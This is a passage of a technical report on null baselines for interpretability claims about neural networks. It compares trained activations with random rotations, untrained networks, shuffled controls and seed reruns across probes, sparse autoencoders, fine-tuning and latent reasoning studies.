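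For texts, the analyst can also shuffle the words of each input. Shuffling keeps the word counts, which alone can produce clusters. If the clusters remain, they do not depend on word order.

### Rotations, permutations and rescalings

Some randomisations leave a plot exactly as it was. Let the rows of $\hat X$ be the centred activations, and let $Q$ be a random rotation, so that the rotated activations are $\hat XQ$. Since $QQ^T = I$,

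$$(\hat XQ)(\hat XQ)^T = \hat XQQ^T\hat X^T = \hat X\hat X^T.$$

PCA scores depend only on this matrix of inner products, so rotation changes nothing in the PCA plot except arbitrary signs (own derivation). Rotation also preserves all distances between points, so it has no systematic effect on t-SNE, UMAP or k-means. If an analyst used rotations as the null for clusters in a PCA plot, every null draw would tie with the real network and the p-value would always be 1, however strong the clusters were.

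Random rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons. Suppose one unit in a layer of 4,096 responds only to French. A random rotation spreads this direction over all the units, and the largest response in any one of them is typically about 0.06 of the original (own arithmetic). If the real network has units far more selective than the best units after rotation, its individual neurons do have a special role. The measure of selectivity still has to be chosen carefully. ReLU activations are never negative and often exactly zero, and rotation destroys both properties, so a measure that rewards zeros would favour the real units even if they represented nothing.

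Permuting whole neurons is an even weaker intervention. It reorders the units of a hidden layer and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The network computes the same function, and its activations are only reordered, which is a special case of a rotation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* uses this to check that a reading of the weights doesn't depend on the order of the units, and verifies on 4,096 random inputs that the outputs agree to within 0.00001. The check was close to trivial for Claude.

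Moving only the outgoing weights has a very different effect. Let two hidden units have the activations 3 and 1 for some input, and let the output layer be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network chooses class 1. Swapping the columns of $W$ without swapping the units gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix},$$

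and now it chooses class 2 (own example). The output layer still has the same entries and the same singular values, 2 and 1.

*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Kumar and Najan, 2026) proposes this swap as a test of language models that read weights. A model that relies on summary statistics should give the same answer as before the swap, while one that follows the computation should give the new answer. The swap can't serve as a null for a plot of hidden activations, because it leaves them all unchanged.

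Kumar and Najan also found that the test is rarely informative, because it has to meet two conditions. A predictor that uses only what the swap preserves must succeed on the original networks, since otherwise there is no rival explanation to rule out, and the effect must be specific to the chosen swap. Among 60 networks trained on CIFAR-10, weight statistics predicted accuracy, but the effect of swapping two random columns predicted the effect of the chosen swap almost perfectly (correlation 0.975). When they looked at individual images, the effect became specific, but their predictors did worse than always guessing the most common class. They had to construct networks that met both conditions. On those networks, an open-weight language model followed the rewired computation on 90.6% of the changed inputs and the original one on 1.0%.

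A third operation, rescaling a unit, changes the plot but not the function. In a ReLU network, one can multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. In a layer of 4,096 unrelated units with equal variance, the first principal component would explain about 0.02% of the variance before this change and 71% after it (own arithmetic). *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) notes that distances between hidden activations depend on such conventions, and tests standard measures of similarity between networks on networks with rescaled units. None of the eight measures that returned a value gave the result expected for equivalent networks. A difference between a trained network and a random one in a PCA plot may therefore come from the relative scale of the units, which need not affect what the network computes.

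| Control | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | Architecture, inputs, starting scale | Everything learned | The pattern needs training |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Embeddings | All later learning | Later layers add to the embeddings |
| One re-initialised block | The other blocks | What that block learned | That block contributes |
| Shuffled entries | Weight values in each layer | Arrangement, singular values | Arrangement matters, not just the values |
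| Random singular vectors | Gains | Directions | The learned directions matter |
| Random singular values | Directions | Gains | The learned gains matter |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Learning so far | Later learning | The pattern appears at a certain stage |
| Labels shuffled in the analysis | Network and activations | Link to the labels | A probe beats chance |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, optimiser, inputs | The real task | The pattern comes from the task |
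| Shuffled word order | Word counts | Order | The pattern depends on order |
| Random rotation of activations | Distances, PCA plot | Identity of single units | Single neurons are special |
| Consistent permutation of neurons | Function, PCA plot | Order of the units | The analysis ignores the order |
| Output columns permuted alone | Hidden activations, gains of the output layer | Pairing of units with outputs | A weight reader follows the computation |

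### Which difference from a random network matters?

Training usually makes some weights larger, changes how often units are active, and adjusts the scale and shift of normalisation layers. A freshly initialised network has none of these changes, so any of them could explain why it looks different from a trained one. In a transformer, for instance, larger query and key weights make attention sharper, whatever the network has learned to attend to.

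Spiridonov and colleagues tested such explanations by copying one trained property at a time onto a random layer and measuring what share of the input's variance a linear decoder could recover. They replaced only the layer under study and fed it the inputs it receives in the trained network, which avoids the problem of later layers receiving inputs they were not trained on. Surprisingly, in 10 of 13 networks, trained layers preserved less of their input on average than random ones.

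Copying the singular vectors raised recovery in 11 of the 13. Copying the singular values lowered it in all 13, as did shifting each channel's bias until the channel was active as often as in the trained network. These effects can cancel. In ResNet-50, the average difference between trained and random layers was only −0.003, but the singular vectors alone contributed +0.035, the singular values −0.021 and the activity level −0.022. Finding no difference between a trained layer and a fresh random draw therefore doesn't mean that training left the layer unchanged.

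To decide whether a control accounts for the difference between trained and random layers, Spiridonov and colleagues fixed a rule before looking at the results. If $R^2(l)$ is the recovery at layer $l$, a control passes when

$$\frac{\sum_l\big(R^2_{\text{trained}}(l)-R^2_{\text{control}}(l)\big)^2}{\sum_l\big(R^2_{\text{trained}}(l)-R^2_{\text{random}}(l)\big)^2} \le 0.5,$$

provided that the typical gap between trained and random layers is at least 0.02. They had eight candidates, including combinations such as singular values plus activity level. At least one passed in five of the nine networks trained on ImageNet.

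| Network | Best control | Share of squared gap removed | Typical gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Activity level | 87% | 36% |
| DenseNet121 | Normalisation scale and shift | 87% | 36% |
| SqueezeNet | Activity level | 79% | 46% |
| MobileNetV2 | Singular vectors, equal gains | 77% | 48% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Normalisation scale and shift | 67% | 57% |

The last column, calculated for this report, is the square root of the remaining squared gap. It shows that the rule is lenient, since a control can pass with 71% of the typical gap remaining. No control passed for VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or GoogLeNet.

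Taking the best of several candidates also makes a pass more likely. Each of the nine networks had between four and seven candidates, since not every candidate is defined for every network. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore treat a pass as consistent with a mechanism, not as proof of it. Still, in AlexNet, random filters with the right activity level can reproduce most of the apparent effect of training. Anyone who had compared only trained and freshly initialised filters could easily have attributed that effect to learned features.

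### Randomising the analysis instead of the network

An analyst can also leave the network unchanged and randomise a step of the analysis. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) does this in a study of whether one set of features can describe a layer of a language model in all contexts. It sorts about 200,000 activations from a Llama model with 3 billion weights into 128 clusters and runs PCA in each, keeping 32 directions. It then estimates how to translate each cluster's coordinates into those of its neighbours. Shearing measures how far this translation differs from the one implied by the PCA directions alone, and holonomy measures how far these differences fail to cancel along a closed loop of clusters.

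Javidnia built the null by replacing each cluster's PCA directions with random ones, while keeping the activations, clusters and links between clusters. The mean holonomy rose from 0.554 to 1.002 and the median shearing from 0.206 to 0.644. Javidnia concludes that the measurements depend on learned local structure and not on an arbitrary choice of axes.

The second half of that conclusion holds, but the null can't show that the structure is learned. If the variance is evenly spread, 32 random directions in 3,072 dimensions capture about 1% of it, so almost any directions fitted to the data would capture more. For two unrelated translations, the formulas give a holonomy of 1 and a shearing of 0.71 (own derivation), and the null's values are close to these. The null therefore shows what happens when the axes carry almost no information about the data. A claim about learning should be tested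 against an untrained network, because its neighbouring clusters may also have similar PCA directions.

The null is also the wrong comparison for the study's main claim, which is that the real holonomy is too large for one set of features to work everywhere. Supporting that claim requires a real value higher than the value from data in which one set of features does work. Estimation error alone might produce a substantial holonomy. If the disagreements between neighbouring clusters were independent and had no preferred direction, a shearing of 0.206 per link would add up to a holonomy of about 0.55 around a loop of four links (own arithmetic). When Javidnia removed the least reliable links, the mean holonomy fell to 0.456, though only 17 of the 84 loops remained. Running the same clustering and PCA on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations would show how much of the holonomy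 the method produces by itself.

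## Which patterns in trained activations survive comparison with untrained networks?

Probes allow the cleanest comparison because their held-out score is a single number that researchers can compute for a trained network and for many random ones. A linear probe also projects activations onto a single direction chosen using labels. If the probe does equally well on random weights, a plot in which two classes separate along that direction is little evidence of training.

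### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained language models with 100 randomised ones on three tasks. For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, rotating until every sentence has been tested. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin. But no layer differed significantly from the 100 randomised networks, although later layers came progressively closer.

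Despite this result, training may have taught BERT something about sentiment. Each probe had 900 training sentences in 768 dimensions, or about 1.2 sentences per dimension (own arithmetic). With so few, a flat boundary can separate even randomly labelled Gaussian noise, so a probe without a strong penalty on large weights could fit its training sentences perfectly, including their noise. This would lower the test scores of trained and random networks alike and make them hard to tell apart. With many more sentences, the trend towards the later layers might become a clear difference.

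The second task was to predict each word's part of speech in 500 sentences, with one probe per layer. As in earlier studies, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The probes did much better than a baseline that always guesses the most common tag, but only those in the middle layers clearly beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, since even random layers pass much of it on from the embeddings. The relevant quantity, according to the paper, is therefore the trained network's gain over the random ones. In a hypothetical example, guessing the most common tag gives 30% accuracy, a random network 82% and a trained one 90%. Training then accounts for only 8 of the 60 points by which the trained network beats guessing.

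An increment near zero is harder to interpret because opposite effects of training can cancel, as Spiridonov and colleagues found in ResNet-50. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a cleaner test, in which a linear probe can't recover the answer from the tokens at all. One such target would be whether a sentence contains an odd number of negations (own example).

With only 100 random networks, no single layer can pass a Bonferroni correction for twelve layers, even if it beats all 100. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and the correction requires 0.0042 (own arithmetic). Comparing only the best layer of each network avoids the problem.

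The third task was the place-name test on Pythia-160m. The probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) was about 0.45 on the trained embeddings, and random blocks lowered it to about 0.38. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the mean of 100 networks with random blocks.

A difference of 25 standard deviations is overwhelming statistically, but it doesn't give the size of the improvement. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, the gain would be only 0.05 in $R^2$ (own arithmetic). The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain, but that also requires the last layer to score above the embeddings' 0.45. The comparison shows that the trained blocks keep or rebuild more geographical information than random ones.

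### A network that builds molecules

A more surprising case comes from drug discovery, because the probe's target was the property that the network had been rewarded for. SynFlowNet builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a version whose reward was a standard score for drug-likeness. They took a vector of 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes for eleven properties.

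In the first checks, probes for yes-or-no properties fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so they weren't merely memorising. Near-identical molecules in the training and test sets might also have inflated the scores, so the researchers repeated the analysis with no molecular core appearing in both sets. The network's scores hardly changed, but a baseline built from simple molecular descriptors and fingerprints got worse. On drug-likeness, the baseline fell from slightly above the network's score to slightly below it. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the network had learned more general chemistry than the descriptors capture.

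Then they ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the architecture.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness, $R^2$ | 0.586 | 0.581 ± 0.016 |
| Largest gain from training, any property | 0.036 | |
| Molecular size and weight | | Slightly better |

The properties are all functions of the molecular graph, which the network receives as input. Random layers preserve enough information about the graph for a linear probe to predict the properties.

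A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation, and the ± 0.016 reflects variation between probe splits, not between networks. By the Monte Carlo formula, one null network can't give a p-value below 1/2. The useful evidence here is the size of the gap, since a gain of 0.005 would be unimportant even if comparison with a thousand random networks confirmed it. The team did not run the untrained network on the harder split, where the trained one had overtaken the descriptors, so that apparent advantage still hasn't been compared with an untrained baseline.

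The trained network generates high-reward molecules that an untrained copy can't, so training did change it. These probes can't detect what changed. The network chooses the next reaction, and none of the eleven probe targets concerns that choice.

### Concepts in the signs of activations

A null can also be easy to beat. For *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang kept only the sign of each number in an activation and asked whether single dimensions mark concepts such as animals or emotions. They fed tokens to four language models one at a time. For a concept with 50 example tokens, let $p^+$ be the share of those tokens for which a dimension is positive, and $p^-$ the same share among all other tokens. The dimension's score is

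$$\frac{1+|p^+-p^-|}{2}.$$

A dimension that is positive for 95% of animal names and 20% of other tokens scores 0.875. This is close to the typical result in the trained models, where the best dimension for each concept averaged between 0.854 and 0.877, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 in models with random weights. The researchers counted a concept as detectable if its best dimension scored at least 0.75. At the layers they chose, all 175 concepts were detectable in three of the trained models and 168 of 171 in the fourth, compared with between 0 and 11 of 175 in the random ones.

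The random networks' scores are about what chance would produce. In an untrained network, the embeddings for "cat" and "dog" are as unrelated as those for any two tokens, so the embeddings for 50 animal names are 50 arbitrary vectors. If each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest-scoring of 2,560 dimensions scores about 0.63 (own arithmetic). Nalagatla and colleagues got similar figures when they replaced the concepts in trained models with random sets of 50 tokens. The 95th percentile of those scores was between 0.63 and 0.65.

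The concepts therefore come from training, and the gap is large. This is still a modest claim, because the test's input contains no information about meaning that random layers could pass on, so any network that has learned which words are alike should beat this null. Much of the learning also seems to be in the embeddings, where the same method detected between 163 and 175 concepts before any layer had run. Showing that later layers organise the concepts further would require a comparison with the null from the place-name test, which uses trained embeddings and random blocks.

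The result holds on tokens that weren't used to choose the dimensions, so it isn't an artefact of fitting the dimensions to the examples. On Gemma 3-4B, the researchers chose the dimensions using 80% of each concept's tokens and tested them on the rest. The average AUC, the probability that a concept token ranks above a non-concept token, was 0.990.

Another pattern in the same paper does not survive the comparison. Plots of all the dimensions of an activation across the layers, with twenty prompts overlaid, showed a banded lattice that widened with depth and looked the same for every prompt. Randomly initialised models for language, images and sound produced the lattice too. Training only changed its interior, from an even, symmetric pattern to a pinched and lopsided one.

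A random walk probably explains the widening. Each block of a transformer adds a vector to the activation, and in an untrained network these vectors are nearly unrelated. If they are about equally long, the spread of each dimension's values grows with the square root of the number of blocks, so it is six times as large after 36 blocks as after one (own derivation). The activation's path from layer to layer is then a random walk in a high-dimensional space, and its PCA projection will be a parabola. Plots of how a model's "thinking" moves through its layers therefore need the same random-walk baseline as plots of weights during training.

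### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features and describe each one from the inputs that activate it. Two controls test different parts of this procedure, and their results are easy to confuse.

One control randomises the network and trains the autoencoder as usual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that Heap and colleagues (2025) did this and found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. A feature can therefore be easy to describe even if the network did not learn it.

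One likely reason is that activations cluster by token even in an untrained network. An autoencoder can assign a direction to "film", and anyone who inspects the inputs that activate it will find "film" each time, which accurately describes the vocabulary but not anything the network learned. Features for a topic or a language could also appear, because random attention mixes in the surrounding words (own reasoning). A feature that responds to isolated synonyms with no tokens in common would be much better evidence of learning, because random embeddings are no more similar for synonyms than for other words.

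The other control keeps the trained network but restricts the autoencoder's training. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) constrained the autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An autoencoder can therefore score well without finding the network's own directions. The result doesn't test whether the network learned anything, because the activations still came from a trained network.

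Large dictionaries partly explain this, because a larger dictionary will score higher in an evaluation that picks its best feature, even if training contributed little. Suppose two classes lie 20 standard deviations apart in 2,560 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction. A single random direction hardly separates them, but the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.08 with the direction between the class means. It separates the classes by about 1.6 standard deviations, enough to classify 79% of the points correctly (own calculation).

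Trained directions still have an advantage on some tasks. Nalagatla and colleagues compared a trained autoencoder with a dictionary of about 16,000 sign patterns read directly from Gemma's output matrix, without training a dictionary or running the model. These patterns come from trained weights, so they are not random, but the comparison does show how much a trained dictionary adds. The task was to classify texts using a probe on the best few features, and the table gives average accuracy over four data sets at a late layer.

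| Features used | Trained autoencoder | Patterns from the output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 94.6% |

The autoencoder's lead is largest when the probe may use only one feature. Much of this lead comes from identifying the language of a text, which the autoencoder did almost perfectly with two features. On guessing occupations from biographies, the dictionaries were nearly equal throughout. At a much earlier layer, though, the autoencoder was still 3.2 percentage points ahead with 50 features. So a trained dictionary seems most useful for representing a property with very few features, and less necessary when a probe can combine many.

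In the molecule study, A S and colleagues found separate autoencoder features for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine. For each feature, all of the 30 molecules that activated it most contained the element, compared with at most 17% of 30 molecules that did not activate it. This result still lacks the first control because, as they point out, nobody has trained the autoencoder on the untrained network's activations. Atom types are part of the input, so the same features could well appear there.

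Most of these features also changed from run to run. Retraining the autoencoder with another seed and matching each feature to its closest counterpart gave an average cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of the features had a match above 0.5, a level no random pair reached.

### Patterns credited to fine-tuning

The right baseline for a claim about a later stage of training is the network that entered that stage, because an untrained network would differ in far too many ways. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested several such claims on Qwen3-1.7B. They used autoencoder features at two layers, linked features that were active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

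In this graph, the top 1% of receiving features had 42.7% of the incoming weight, far more than in a null that shuffled the weights among the links. Someone who looked only at a model after reinforcement learning, and used only that shuffle, could have attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning. The concentration is real, but reinforcement learning did not cause it, because the base model, which had received none, was just as concentrated and had nearly all the same hubs.

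Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, did change the graph. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between two graphs as the fraction of all their links that appear in only one of them. The fine-tuned models were between 0.057 and 0.062 from the base, so about 300 of the 10,000 links had changed. But two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds differed by 0.034 to 0.038, or between 175 and 195 links (own arithmetic). Changing only the seed therefore produced a difference more than half as large as the one between the fine-tuned models and the base. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar excess over the difference between seeds.

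Four seeded runs can't support a very small p-value. If the base were one more draw from the same family as the runs, it would be the odd one out with probability up to 1/5. Four runs of preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, give a better comparison. They trained for the same number of steps, and all four stayed closer to the base than any supervised run did. If the two recipes had the same effect, the probability of such a clean split would be at most 2/70, or 0.029 (own arithmetic from the researchers' formula).

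The effect of supervised fine-tuning also appeared when a random dictionary replaced the trained one, so it is a change in the activations as a whole and doesn't depend on the autoencoder having found meaningful features. The effect also doesn't establish that fine-tuning changed how the model works, because in the study's causal tests, the links that had moved did not consistently matter more in the fine-tuned model.

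### Circles and tetrahedra

Some claims about activations concern how a few concepts are arranged, such as weekdays in a ring. The null for these claims can often be calculated without running a network, because an untrained network gives unrelated tokens unrelated vectors, whose geometry is known. The calculations below are this report's own.

In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated vectors of equal length are all nearly the same distance apart. Three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle, and four form a nearly regular tetrahedron. In 4,096 dimensions, the edge lengths typically differ by about 1%. So if the activations for four concepts form a tetrahedron, four arbitrary vectors would form one too, as would the averages of four groups of noise points. A square would be more interesting, because its diagonals are longer than its sides.

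Seven unrelated weekday vectors spread their variance equally over six components, so the first two explain about 33%, compared with 100% for a perfect ring. The order of the days provides a second test. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in $6!/2 = 360$ orders, ignoring starting point and direction. If each weekday is a single token, all of these orders are equally likely in an untrained network, so the calendar order appears with probability 1/360. Finding it in one plot chosen in advance is therefore good evidence that the order was learned. But an analyst who looks through five pairs of components at twelve layers has 60 chances, and the probability of finding at least one correct ring may be as high as 1/6.

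Fitting the ring with labels removes even this protection, because some projection of seven points in thousands of dimensions will put them exactly where the analyst wants. To guard against this, the analyst can fit the projection on six days and check where the seventh lands. If the vectors are unrelated, the seventh lands at the average position of the other six, which is close to the centre and on the side opposite its correct position.

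Numbers need more care because they can share tokens. In an untrained network that splits years into digits and averages over them, 1985 and 1986 have a similarity of 0.75, since three of their four digits agree, while 1985 and 2004 have a similarity of 0. A plot of years may therefore show clusters by decade or century before any training. But 1985 and 1925 also have a similarity of 0.75, so shared digits would not explain an arrangement by actual distance in years.

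### Lobes in latent reasoning

Some language models reason without writing their steps in words. Before they answer, they feed their last activation back in as the next input several times. The Coconut training method gradually replaces written steps with these "latent thoughts", while CODI trains the model to imitate a version of itself that writes the steps out.

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, recorded six latent thoughts for each of 8,792 arithmetic problems and ran PCA on all of them together. The points formed two lobes. With Coconut, the first two thoughts lay in one lobe, the last two in the other, and the middle two in between. With CODI, the first two lay on one side and the last three on the other. The average paths for correct and incorrect answers almost coincided in Coconut. They reasonably concluded that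 the lobes reflect the stage of the process rather than whether the answer was correct.

Their broader claim is that the models have "structured, non-random dynamics": CODI is drawn to a stable attractor, while Coconut expands unstably. They report no comparison with an untrained network, shuffled data or a random walk for this claim.

A random walk of six positions would produce similar lobes. Its scores on the first component are proportional to 0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71 and −0.97, so two positions lie towards each end and two in between (own arithmetic). All the problems would have to follow the same walk, because thousands of independent walks would not share a component. But one network produces all the thoughts, so each step can have its own average position across problems. If neighbouring steps have similar averages, we should expect two lobes.

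The other measurements, which use the full vectors, also need a null baseline. One is the cosine between successive movements, which was mostly negative in CODI and which the paper interprets as movement in opposing directions. The expected cosine is 0 for a random walk, but −0.5 for six unrelated vectors of equal length, because each movement away from a vector partly undoes the movement towards it (own derivation). Negative values could therefore come from independent variation at each step, without any oscillation.

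Another measure is the logarithm of the ratio between one step's length and the previous one's. In Coconut it spiked at the third thought, which Duraipandian and colleagues interpret as the model exploring several lines of reasoning. They also report that the step from the second thought to the third was unusually short, a possible sign of premature convergence. These are probably the same event, because a step of ordinary length after a short one always produces a large ratio.

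The grouping of the steps depends on the projection. PCA put CODI's early and late thoughts at opposite ends, while UMAP put the first and last thoughts in one cluster and the middle ones in another. The UMAP projection used only five neighbours, which makes spurious islands more likely. A natural next step would be to feed an untrained copy of the network its own activations six times and repeat the analysis. The untrained copy's activations might also converge, since random layers tend to make different inputs more alike.

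In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran controls on these two methods, but for other patterns and with trained networks. Earlier researchers had reported that Coconut's thoughts resemble a breadth-first search, which follows several paths through a graph at once. As the thoughts progressed, the model put more probability on the nodes that lead to the answer. Their most useful control kept the training schedule but replaced the thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so there was no feedback, and the same pattern appeared. When they instead kept the feedback and disturbed the schedule, the pattern reversed.

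The findings for arithmetic were similar. CODI's thoughts can be decoded into intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad, but the control without feedback produced such results more often. Both patterns were nearly absent in GPT-2 before training on these tasks. They therefore depend on training, but not on the feedback that was supposed to explain them.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts and measured the change in accuracy.

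| Model and task | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph search | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI, graph search | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI, arithmetic | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The search-like pattern thus appeared on a task that Coconut could solve equally well without its thoughts. The model may still have used the thoughts when they were present and solved the task another way when they weren't, and strongly amplifying certain directions in them did change some answers. The thoughts clearly matter on arithmetic, so their geometry is worth studying, but their importance there isn't evidence for the attractor or any other particular interpretation of the lobes.

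| Claim | Null used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's layers learned sentiment | 100 fresh initialisations | No layer distinguishable, with a rising trend |
| BERT's layers learned parts of speech | 100 fresh initialisations | Only the middle layers stand out |
| Pythia's blocks encode location | Trained embeddings with 100 sets of random blocks | Last layers clearly above the null |
| A molecule network learned drug-likeness | One untrained network | No meaningful difference |
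| Signs of dimensions mark concepts | Random weights | Survives by a wide margin |
| Activations form a widening lattice through training | Random weights | Outline fails, inner asymmetry survives |
| Interpretable autoencoder features show learning | Autoencoder on a random transformer | Fails as a general rule |
| Good autoencoder scores require learned directions | Nearly random directions, trained network | Fails on several evaluations |
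| Reinforcement learning concentrates the feature graph | Base model | Fails |
| Supervised fine-tuning changes the feature graph | Reruns with other seeds | Survives on two models |
| Feedback produces search-like latent thoughts | Same training schedule without feedback | Fails |
| Lobes and step lengths show an attractor in latent reasoning | None | Untested |
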